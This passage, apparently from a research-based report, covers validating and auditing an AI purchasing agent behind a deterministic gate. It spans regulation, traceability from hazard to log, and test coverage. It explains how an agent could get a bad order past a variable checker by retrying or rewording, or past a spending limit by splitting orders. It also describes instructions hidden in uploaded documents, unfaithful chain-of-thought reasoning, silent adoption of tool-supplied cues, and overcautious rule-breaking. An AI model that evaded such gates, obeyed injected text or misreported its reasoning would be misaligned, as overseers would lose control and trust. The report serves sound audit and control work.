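The best reason to require determinism is that it helps past test results apply to future use. Drapeau describes validation as a claim of continuity, that test results stay meaningful as long as the system in use is sufficiently connected to the tested one. With a frozen, deterministic checker, an engineer can replay an order and get the same decision, which makes it easier to investigate an error and confirm that a correction worked.

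Determinism does not make a checker accurate, however, and it adds less to a statistical test than one might expect. Suppose a checker lets bad order *i* through with probability *pᵢ*. For a deterministic checker, every *pᵢ* is 0 or 1. Either way, the false allow rate *p* is the average of the *pᵢ* over all bad orders. If testers draw *n* bad orders at random and run each once, every trial has probability *p* of ending in a false allow, so

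standard error of the measured rate = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The formula for the standard error is the same for both kinds of checker. With a false allow rate of 17% and 500 bad orders, the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The coding-agent checker whose misses varied from run to run was tested on 24 actions, which would also be too few to estimate a deterministic checker's error rate precisely.

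Determinism has real value when a gate faces an agent that keeps retrying. If a checker releases a particular bad order 10% of the time, an agent that submits the order ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A deterministic checker would return the same result all ten times. An agent might still succeed by rewording the order, though, and a company with a variable checker could have the gate keep a record of orders it has already held.

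Developers can also remove most of the variation from a language model by having it always choose the most probable next word. This would not resolve Drapeau's other worries, which seem to be stronger reasons for caution: training data that the user can't inspect, confidence that doesn't track correctness, explanations that may be unfaithful, and changes by the supplier.

Critics of the exclusion reply that drug manufacturers already control processes that vary. The results of a cell-based potency assay, a laboratory test of a medicine's strength, differ from run to run, and operators differ even more. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* uses visual inspection to make a similar argument. Manufacturers define acceptable performance for these processes, qualify the people involved and monitor the results, which don't have to be identical.

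That is a good argument that validation doesn't require identical outputs, but it doesn't show that a language model is as easy to control as an assay. Laboratories can measure how much an assay varies and identify the causes, and assays don't receive forged messages meant to change their results. Forged messages can mislead people too, but two buyers may judge the same message differently, whereas a company that uses one model at every site could make the same mistake at all of them.

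Drapeau accepts that language models pose a harder problem and proposes testing the person and the system together. The precedent comes from manufacturers of sterile medicines, whose operators simulate the normal filling process with a growth medium in place of the product. The result applies to the room, the process and the people in combination. In the purchasing example, the company could send planted bad orders through the agent, the gate and a particular buyer under a normal workload. It would have to reconsider the result if it changed the model, the task or the buyer. Drapeau concedes that a reviewer sees a finished output without a reliable trace of how the model produced it, and that people tend to trust automated systems too much.

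Another reply is that the gate can be deterministic even if the agent is not. This protects against the hazards that the fixed rules cover. But an order for €3,000 of the wrong solvent from an approved supplier satisfies both rules, so only the risk score can stop the language model's mistake from becoming a purchase. The gate also can't make the agent place a forgotten order, and the resulting shortage of raw material could deprive patients of a medicine.

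Regulators could reasonably require deterministic conditions for the worst hazards wherever engineers can write them. A rule that bars companies from using language models at all because they are not deterministic is harder to defend. PIC/S's draft does not distinguish between these two requirements, and it bars language models from critical applications without considering the rest of the system.

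### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA has taken a different approach. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, does not single out language models for exclusion. The aim is to establish whether a model's output is credible enough for a particular use, in seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
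2. Define the context of use, including the model's role and any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish credibility, with more rigorous work for higher risks.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

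If the model is inadequate, the company can gather more evidence about it, add controls, reduce its influence by using other evidence as well, or abandon the use.

For the purchasing agent, the question might be whether an order can go out without a buyer seeing it. A wrong grade of solvent could have serious consequences. The risk score's influence is high if nothing else would catch the mistake, and lower if the laboratory tests every delivery for grade, in which case the company can justify less demanding evidence for the score. IEC 61508 similarly divides risk reduction among several safeguards, but the FDA's framework has no numerical levels. Two auditors could therefore agree on all seven steps and still disagree about how many test orders are enough.

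The guidance covers AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI that only makes a company's operations more efficient, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary purchasing agent. Drapeau still described it as a draft in August 2026. IFPMA (2026), the international federation of drug manufacturers, also lists FRAME, an FDA advanced manufacturing initiative that treats AI as a priority. Existing manufacturing rules apply in the meantime, and the FDA relied on one in its April 2026 warning letter to Purolea about inadequate review of AI-generated documents.

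### US banking guidance

Since 2011, US banks have had guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Bankers call the new version SR 26-2, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It covers model development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products.

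OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. It excludes deterministic rules with no such theory behind their design or use. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes.

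Suppose a bank's agent releases payments and has a gate much like the purchasing agent's. The table shows how the definition applies to each part.

| Part of the system | Within the guidance? |
|---|---|
| Language model that proposes payments | No, because it is generative AI |
| List of approved payees | No, because it is a deterministic rule |
| Payment limit that a manager chose | No, for the same reason |
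| Payment limit derived from a statistical model of losses | Arguably, because a statistical theory underlies its design |
| Fraud score from a conventional classifier | Yes |
| Fraud score from a language model | No, because it is generative AI |

A gate that combined fixed rules with a language model could therefore fall wholly outside the guidance. The bank could take its fraud check out of scope by replacing a conventional classifier with a language model, which would usually be harder to validate. The agencies probably didn't intend this. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell infers that they narrowed the definition to cover fewer systems and to give banks more certainty about simple tools.

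A bank must still manage the risk of anything the guidance doesn't cover. Under a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, the bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls in those cases. An auditor can therefore still ask the bank why it chose its controls, but can't look up what the agencies would accept. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* likewise complains that bankers have to work out how to handle agentic AI themselves.

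The exclusion also has less practical effect than it would in a binding rule. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the OCC bulletin says that non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism, which seems to leave room for it when poor model management contributes to another problem. Binding requirements for gates come from other rules, such as the US market access rule for brokers. In April, the agencies said they would soon request information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

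### Aviation

European aviation bodies are starting with simpler kinds of machine learning. A group at EUROCAE, which co-produced DO-178C, is preparing ED-324, a standard for developing aeronautical equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group has left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to a separate report due in June 2027, which will also include supporting information and example uses.

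The group's stated purpose includes finding ways to certify AI that has "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". It thus treats variability as an engineering problem, whereas the medicines inspectors used it as a reason for exclusion. ED-324 is still not a standard for language-model agents. It covers equipment in aircraft and on the ground, so it probably wouldn't apply to an airline's purchasing agent.

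The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. They respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and are meant to provide a framework that EASA can later extend to more areas of aviation. EASA is also extending its technical guidance in a separate concept paper. The previous issue covered AI that assists people or cooperates with them. The proposed third issue, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. An agent that acts without approval resembles advanced automation, but EASA's announcement doesn't list language models among the added techniques.

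### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. It does not exempt language models for being novel or give special treatment to systems with deterministic outputs. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery. Annex III includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. It does not include buying solvent, so the high-risk duties would probably not apply to the purchasing agent.

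Suppose a bank's agent decides on personal loans, and its gate approves small loans when a learned score is favourable and escalates the rest to a loan officer. Four articles are especially relevant to the evidence an auditor needs about this gate.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the agent's life. The provider, who would be the bank if it built the agent itself, must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The Act therefore accepts statistical evidence, as Annex 22 does, but unlike Annex 22 it does not require a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces.

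Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risky situations and substantial modifications. The article doesn't specify which fields a loan agent's log must contain. An auditor would want at least the proposed decision, the score, the version of the gate and the officer's response, because it would be hard to reconstruct why a loan was approved without them.

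Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override a decision and stop the system. An "approve" button is not enough if the officer can't see why the gate escalated the loan. But the article is about making oversight possible, so a bank could satisfy much of it through good design without measuring how many bad loans its officers catch.

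Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. It also requires resilience against outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. For an agent, these would include an applicant who hides instructions to the language model in an uploaded document.

Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) write in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that an outside organisation, known as a notified body, must check the conformity of AI safety components in machinery. They mention a possible shortage of such bodies. For most Annex III uses, including credit assessment, the provider assesses conformity itself. The provider of a loan agent could therefore complete the required procedure without anyone independent examining the agent's gate.

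None of these duties applies yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) reports.

Slow progress on technical standards was one of the main reasons for the delay. The articles use words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing harmonised standards to make the requirements more concrete. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Until then, providers have to justify their own interpretation. Locherer and colleagues found that notified bodies had an accepted, systematic way to assess conventional software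 but not AI. They attribute much of the difficulty to a "semantic gap", meaning the lack of a written specification, which also makes the older safety standards hard to apply to trained models.

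## Traceability from hazard to rule, test and log

A written specification is of little use to an auditor who can't connect it to the running software. Traceability means keeping a record of the links between hazards, requirements, code, tests and logs so that people can follow them in both directions. An auditor can start with a hazard and find the requirement that addresses it, the code that implements the requirement, and the test that checks the code. The auditor can also start with a line of gate code and find the requirement and hazard that justify it.

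Forward tracing reveals hazards that nobody dealt with and requirements that nobody tested, while backward tracing reveals code that has no reason to be there. Suppose an engineer added a line that skips the supplier check for orders marked "urgent" to get through a busy week, then forgot about it. Forward tracing would miss the line because every hazard would still lead to a rule and a passing test. An auditor would find it by asking for the reason behind each line of the gate.

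Rempel (2016) points out in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* that IEC 61508, DO-178C, ISO 26262 and FDA guidance all require traceability. Traceability links also show which code and tests a new requirement affects.

### One rule from end to end

Take the rule that the purchasing agent may buy only from approved suppliers. A trace for it might look like this (the identifiers are as fictional as the company):

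| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard H3 | Solvent from a supplier that the company has never inspected contains an impurity, which gets into a medicine |
| Requirement R7 | The gate releases an order only if the supplier's number is on the approved list in force at that moment |
| Requirement R8 | If the gate cannot read the list, it escalates the order |
| Code | The function that looks up the supplier, in version 2.4 of the gate |
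| Test T21 | Approved supplier: the condition passes |
| Test T22 | Unknown supplier number: the gate escalates |
| Test T23 | Supplier removed from the list one minute earlier: the gate escalates |
| Test T24 | The list does not respond: the gate escalates |

R7 refers to the supplier's number because a language model might write a name that closely resembles an approved one. T23 is needed because a programmer might have the gate keep a copy of the list and refresh it overnight. That gate would pass T21 and T22 but violate R7.

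The chain continues into operation. Suppose that on 14 October the agent proposes to buy solvent from supplier 5120, which is not on the list. The gate escalates the order, and a buyer refuses it. The log entry should contain enough to reconstruct both decisions:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Order 118204: 200 litres of solvent, supplier 5120, €3,200 |
| Supplier condition (R7) | Failed: 5120 not on version 88 of the list |
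| Amount condition (R2) | Passed: €3,200, limit €5,000 |
| Risk condition (R11) | Passed: score 0.12, threshold 0.30 |
| Gate's decision | Escalate, 09:12:07 |
| Buyer's decision | Refuse, 09:40:51, with the buyer's identity and reason |
| Versions | Gate, approved list, risk model, threshold, language model, prompt, tools |

The auditor can trace this entry back to R7 and then to H3. The auditor can also run version 2.4 of the gate on the same proposal with version 88 of the list. If the supplier condition now passes, the log or the version records contain an error.

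The entry includes all three conditions even though one failure was enough to hold the order. Most programming languages stop evaluating a chain of ANDs at the first false condition, so a carelessly written gate would log only one reason. In an example from *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026), a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, either of which bars it, but a language model's explanation cited only the assets. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, apply again and be denied a second time.

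Arunkumar defines a reason as a minimal set of facts that guarantees the denial by itself. Changing the facts cited in an explanation can reverse the denial only if the explanation cites at least one fact from every reason. For example, an order for €7,000 from an unapproved supplier is denied for two reasons, {supplier} and {amount}. Someone told only about the supplier would switch to an approved one, and the order would be held again because of the amount.

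The study had 20 language models write audit-log explanations of denials by seven rule systems. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of the explanations disclosed a true reason, but the share that cited enough to make a reversal possible ranged from 23% to 99%. The frontier models reached 92% or more when several reasons applied. The purchasing company doesn't need a language model here, because its gate already determines which conditions failed and a few lines of code can list them. This is close to what Arunkumar recommends.

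### Which requirements can become rules

Before engineers can trace a requirement to code, someone has to write it precisely enough to implement. Koch proposes rewriting each control as a tuple, an ordered list of seven elements:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

Here is how the two fixed rules might look in that form, with details adapted to the purchasing agent:

| Element | Approved suppliers | Spending limit |
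|---|---|---|
| *a*, actor | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent |
| *x*, action | Create a purchase order | Create a purchase order |
| *r*, resource or outside effect | Supplier record | Commitment to pay |
| *φ*, condition | Supplier is not on the approved list | Amount is above €5,000 |
| *δ*, decision | Escalate | Escalate |
| *ε*, evidence | Signed record of the lookup, decision and order | Approval record with identity and time |
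| *o*, owner | Head of purchasing | Finance director |

The first five elements make up an ordinary access rule. Evidence and an owner make the rule auditable, because the auditor then knows which record to request and who must explain a change from €5,000 to €8,000.

Some requirements don't fit this form. Koch gives six criteria for deciding whether software can enforce a requirement while the agent runs. By these criteria, the spending limit is much better suited to such enforcement than "supplier ranking should be fair".

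| Criterion | Spending limit | Fair supplier ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The company must stop the order before it goes out | Unfairness mostly shows up over many orders |
| Facts available beforehand | The amount is in the tool call | The gate can't see how rivals fared over the year |
| Definite rule | Yes | No, because people disagree about what is fair |
| Need for judgment | Little | A great deal |
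| Reversibility | Hard to undo once the supplier ships | The company can correct later rankings |
| Clarity of evidence | The log shows the amount and the result | A log of rankings needs interpretation |

Koch leaves fair ranking to design, audits and human review, so the trace for that requirement ends in an audit report and a register of exceptions. This is a good trace, and better than one made by forcing the requirement into a rule that a gate can enforce. A company might replace "fair" with "the agent must obtain three quotes", which a gate could easily enforce. It could then show an unbroken chain from requirement to code, test and log while the agent still ranked the three quotes unfairly. Koch lists this problem under policy fidelity, which concerns whether a control keeps the meaning of the original objective. An auditor can look for it by comparing the original requirement directly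 with the log.

The spending limit has a milder version of the same problem, because an agent can avoid it by splitting an order. A limit on total weekly spending per supplier would serve its purpose better, and the gate could still enforce it if it can look up earlier orders.

Koch describes the criteria as heuristic and has not tested the method on deployed agents, so there is no evidence yet on how consistently different assessors would apply it. The six questions seem sensible, but an auditor should treat a company's answers as arguments to examine.

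### Where the trace breaks

If the company had no gate and put the supplier rule in the language model's instructions, the trace would run from H3 to R7 and end at a sentence in the prompt. That sentence would only be a request to the model, with no code to enforce it.

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured how often agents break rules they have just restated. The agents played Texas Hold'em in a simulator with a reference action for every decision. In 13.9% of decisions, the agent estimated its inputs correctly and restated the rule, then drew a conclusion that contradicted it. Instructing the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced this to 6.8%. Even with that instruction, an auditor would have to estimate an error rate for a rule that three lines of code could apply every time. With one model, Haiku, 99.5% of these mistakes were on the cautious side,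 but an overcautious purchasing agent could still fail to order something the factory needs.

Looking inside the model doesn't restore traceability either, at least with present tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. An AI agent had to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the transcript alone. One tool's outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The main tests covered only two fairly small models, and similar tools have helped researchers find behaviour that they had deliberately trained into a model, so these results don't settle how useful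 interpretability tools can be.

Changing the input and rerunning the model was much more informative. Gemma-3-27B misstated a function's range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". An auditor who suspects that a supplier's country affects its ranking could change only the country and rerun the model many times. Such tests can show that an input affects an output, but they still don't trace a requirement to any part of the model.

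A company might instead log the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before an answer, and present it as the reason for an order. This text can be fluent yet omit factors that influenced the model's decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes earlier tests in which researchers inserted an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

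Newer measurements come from Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, who tested 15 models whose weights are public. They asked the models for opinions on invented scenarios, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue to the user's own leanings. Sometimes the cue was in the user's message, and sometimes a tool returned it, for example in an email chain. They then checked whether the answer followed the cue and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to do so:

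silent adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records this in 60% of those, silent adoption is 20% of all answers. On every model, silent adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. The researchers also instructed the models to attribute each piece of information to its source, which narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption of cues in the user's message rose.

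These were opinion questions, and following a user's politics is different from following a forged invoice. But the reasoning was least complete when information came through tools, which is how the purchasing agent gets nearly everything it knows about suppliers. The measure also shows only whether the reasoning mentions the decision, not whether the reasoning produced the answer.

An agent's stated reason for a decision can be useful evidence, but it is only a claim to investigate until someone has tested it. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose among candidates and name what a rejected one lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. In the main run, this moved the choice to the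 rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57). A second group of models showed no reliable effect. If a purchasing agent's log contains "rejected supplier B because there is no purity certificate on file", an auditor can check the file, and can add a certificate and see whether the ranking changes.

### Tracing the gate instead

The usual remedy is to trace the gate and treat the model as an untrusted source of proposals. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithful explanations require separating how a decision is made from how its explanation is generated. A gate of fixed rules does this because code makes the decision and the log explains it from the recorded conditions. The log can therefore show why the order didn't go out without anyone knowing why the model proposed supplier 5120.

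Bena, Anisetti and colleagues write in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* that traditional assurance assumes assessors can inspect the whole target and define its expected behaviour beforehand. Neither assumption holds for applications built on closed language models. But assessors can fully inspect the two fixed rules in the purchasing gate and define their expected behaviour beforehand, whatever model supplies the orders.

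The remedy works less well for the learned risk score. A trace can link the hazard of forged messages to a requirement that sets a maximum false allow rate, then to a specific model file and its training data, a test result on orders whose correct treatment is known, and the score in the log. But no part of the model file implements "detect forged messages". If the gate releases a forged order, the auditor can establish that the score was below the threshold, but probably not why. For this condition, the link between requirement and implementation therefore depends entirely on the test result.

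Some hazards, such as a forgotten order, cannot be traced to any rule in the gate. A forgotten order needs a requirement elsewhere, such as a stock alarm that alerts a buyer when supplies fall below two weeks' use. An auditor who started with the gate's code and worked backward would never notice if that requirement were missing, which is a good reason to start with the list of hazards.

### Which version made the decision

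A trace connects particular versions, so its reliability depends on the company's records of which versions were in use. Engineers call keeping these records configuration control. For an agent, it covers the language model, its settings, the prompt, the tool descriptions, the gate's code, the approved list, the risk model and the threshold. The company can log a cryptographic hash of any file it holds, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes.

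The language model is the hardest item to control. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 4.6 in February 2026, 4.7 in April, 4.8 in May, 5 in July and 5.5 in September. A company that adopted every release would have replaced its agent's model five times in ten months.

Companies can avoid some of this by pinning, which means requesting one exact version. Gema and colleagues, for instance, identify the model that scored their transcripts by a name ending in the date 20251001. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can go further and keep the model file. But pinning a hosted model may leave other things free to change. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that users cannot set temperature, top-p and top-k, which control randomness in choosing the next word, on Claude Opus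 5. The researchers used the provider's defaults and recorded the dates of their queries, which is a sensible fallback for a company too. The safeguards around a model can also change. Anthropic updated the behaviour of one set of safeguards within two days of first publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the card's changelog.

When a vendor changes the model, the trace helps the auditor work out which evidence has expired. The draft Annex 22 would require a documented justification for not retesting, and a table like this one could be the basis for it:

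| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Language model or prompt | Tests of the supplier and amount rules | Share of bad orders proposed; the risk score's error rates; how many bad orders buyers catch |
| Tools | Tests of the supplier and amount rules | All of the above, and the check that no tool offers a way round the gate |
| Risk model | Tests of the supplier and amount rules | Both error rates and the choice of threshold, since 0.30 may mean something else on the new scale |
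| Threshold | Stored scores from earlier tests | Both error rates, recalculated from those scores; buyers' workload |
| Approved list | Tests of the code | Proof that an authorised person approved the change |

A new language model can cause an unchanged gate to release more bad orders. Suppose the new model proposes bad orders 3% of the time instead of 1%, and the gate's false allow rate stays at 17%. The gate would then release 1,020 bad orders a year instead of 340, although every test of the gate would give the same result as before.

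An auditor can ask the company to keep a fixed set of purchasing tasks and run the old and new models on each task several times, because single runs could differ by chance. The company has to do this while the old version is still available, so its contract with the vendor should require advance notice of model changes. If the vendor can make changes without notice, running a small sample of the same tasks every day would at least give some warning. The company also needs a fallback while it retests. Keeping the old version running or lowering the threshold for a few weeks is more realistic than sending every order to the buyers, which would be safe in principle but would give them about 550 orders a day at 200,000 a year.

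### Does tracing help?

This record-keeping takes a lot of work, and for a long time nobody had tested whether it was worth the effort. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, ran a controlled experiment in which 71 participants redid real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects. For half of the tasks, participants could use links from the requirements to the code. They sketched their solutions on paper so that programming skill would matter less. With the links, they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

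That is a large effect from a proper experiment, and it is directly relevant to an engineer who has to change a gate without breaking it. The experiment didn't measure whether auditors find more faults with a trace than without one, and correct sketches don't show that the software is safe.

Trace records are often poor, even when companies know that a regulator will read them. Rempel describes an analysis of traceability information that companies had submitted to the FDA for safety-critical medical devices. All the companies had tried to follow the agency's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links, and links so coarse or so fine that it was hard to understand the reason for them.

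Rempel attributes much of the problem to timing, since teams tend to add links as an afterthought and the links become outdated as the software changes. For an agent whose model and prompt change every few months, a trace that was complete at approval could soon be out of date. Rempel built a prototype that checks the links automatically whenever someone changes the software. Such a tool can detect that R8 has no test, but a person still has to judge whether T24 really tests R8.

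Software can also propose missing links. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) calls manual linking cumbersome and error-prone, but notes that defects in the requirements also affect automated recovery. A vague requirement such as "use reputable suppliers" is hard for a person or a program to match to code.

An auditor should therefore test a sample of the links before relying on the rest. For the purchasing gate, the auditor could trace 20 log entries back to hazards, then trace several hazards forward, opening the code and tests each time. The gate has only three conditions, so the auditor could also read all of its code and ask for the reason behind every line.

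## Proofs and coverage tests of the fixed rules

An auditor can read all of the purchasing gate's code, but people overlook mistakes even in short programs. Engineers can also test the code almost exhaustively and prove that some facts about it hold for every possible order. The code receives the risk score as a number, so none of this evidence shows how accurate the score is.

### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

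Coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests exercises. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, define several kinds, three of which appear in the objectives for aircraft software:

- Statement coverage means that the tests run every statement at least once.
- Decision coverage means that every decision, such as the whole expression after an "if", comes out true at least once and false at least once.
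- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the gate's code marks every order "escalate" and then changes the mark to "release" if all three conditions hold. A single order that meets all three runs every statement, so it achieves statement coverage. Decision coverage also requires an order that the gate escalates, and the testers might pick one that fails all three conditions. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed OR instead of AND, an error that would let the gate release any small order from an unapproved supplier.

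MC/DC would expose this mistake. To show that the supplier condition matters by itself, the testers need two orders that differ only in that condition and get different decisions. The amount and the score must be acceptable in both, since otherwise the gate would escalate both orders whatever the supplier. The same reasoning applies to the other two conditions. All three pairs can share the order that passes everything, so four tests are enough:

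| Test | Supplier approved | Amount at most €5,000 | Score below threshold | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Escalate |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Escalate |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Escalate |

A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC and 2ⁿ to cover every combination, so the three conditions here need at least four tests for MC/DC and eight for every combination. The difference grows quickly as conditions are added. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five Level A avionics units, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests per second would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC might need 37 tests.

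The four tests can still miss a fault. Suppose the programmer typed "==" (equals) instead of "&&" (and) between the first two conditions. The gate would release any low-score order for which the supplier and amount conditions were both true or both false. It would give the right answer in all four tests, and the tests would even satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code. But it would also release a low-score €7,000 order from an unapproved supplier. Because there are only three conditions, the company should test all eight combinations.

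Full coverage also can't reveal a missing condition. If the programmer forgot to check the currency, the code contains no currency condition for the tests to cover. For this reason, DO-178B has developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests missed. Missed code may mean that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code serves no purpose. This measurement would reveal the forgotten exception for "urgent" orders, because no test based on a requirement would set an order to urgent.

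### Tests around €5,000

MC/DC needs one amount that satisfies the limit and one that doesn't. Testers could use €3,200 and €7,000 and not notice if the programmer had set the limit at €6,000. Boundary tests use values at the limit and inputs that the rule's author may not have considered. In the tests below, the supplier is approved and the score is low.

| Amount in the tool call | Correct decision | Fault that the test could expose |
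|---|---|---|
| €4,999.99 | Release | The limit is too low |
| €5,000.00 | Release | The code uses "less than" instead of "at most" |
| €5,000.01 | Escalate | The limit is too high, or the code rounds to whole euros |
| 4,900 pounds sterling | Escalate | The code compares the number and ignores the currency |
| No amount | Escalate | The code treats a missing value as zero |
| €7.000, German notation for seven thousand | Escalate | The code reads the amount as seven euros |

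An order with no amount could realistically pass the limit check. In JavaScript, for example, "null" counts as zero in this kind of comparison. The original rule doesn't cover missing amounts or foreign currencies, so the testers have to ask the rule's owner how to handle them, which may be more useful than the test itself. The risk score also needs boundary tests. With a threshold of 0.30, a score of exactly 0.30 should send the order to a buyer.

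Wrong limits occur even in careful projects. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the software that kept a NASA science satellite pointing the right way and found a threshold a thousand times too high. They found it with ordinary functional tests, before they measured coverage.

### Does coverage find faults?

Dupuy and Leveson wanted to know whether MC/DC was worth its cost. They first tested the satellite's 6,000 lines of code against its specification, then measured coverage and added tests until they reached MC/DC. Most of the code the first tests missed handled errors, such as a failed sensor. The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time and uncovered several faults. In one case, the developers had changed the record of whether the solar panels were open from one bit to four, but parts of the code still used the old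 format. The software therefore chose the wrong figures for the satellite's balance, but the effect was too small to notice in simulations.

This evidence supports MC/DC, but it comes from only one project. In that program, 11% of decisions combined several conditions, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. The most relevant finding for the purchasing gate may be that testers neglect error handling, since error-handling code determines what the gate does when the supplier database fails.

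*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014), a much larger study, reached a less favourable conclusion. The researchers drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the existing tests of five large Java programs. A tool made small changes to the programs, such as removing a call or altering a constant, and the researchers counted how many of these artificial faults each set detected. Sets with higher coverage detected more faults, but they also contained more tests. Among sets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate. For one program, controlling for size reduced it from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

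The study measured a related criterion, which requires every combination of conditions, rather than MC/DC itself. Its test sets also rarely reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier studies had found a benefit. Tests of the purchasing gate can easily reach 100%.

Comparing test sets of equal size also has a statistical problem. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which Holmes from the earlier study co-wrote, points out that if nearly every set detects a fault, or nearly none does, the correlation between coverage and fault detection has to be small even when coverage matters. Using 231 real faults, the researchers selected tests one by one, keeping those that increased coverage, and compared them with the same number of random tests. The tests chosen for coverage were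 more likely to detect the fault. However, when the researchers shrank a good test set to the minimum that preserved its coverage, it lost much of its ability to detect faults.

Coverage therefore helps engineers choose which tests to add, but it is a poor measure of how well the finished set detects faults. An auditor can get a better measure from mutation testing, which involves planting faults to see whether the tests catch them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, test sets that caught all the planted faults usually caught the real one too. For the purchasing gate, an engineer could change "at most" to "less than", €5,000 to €50,000, and "&&" to "==", one at a time, and check that at least one test fails after each change.

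### Proving a property for every order

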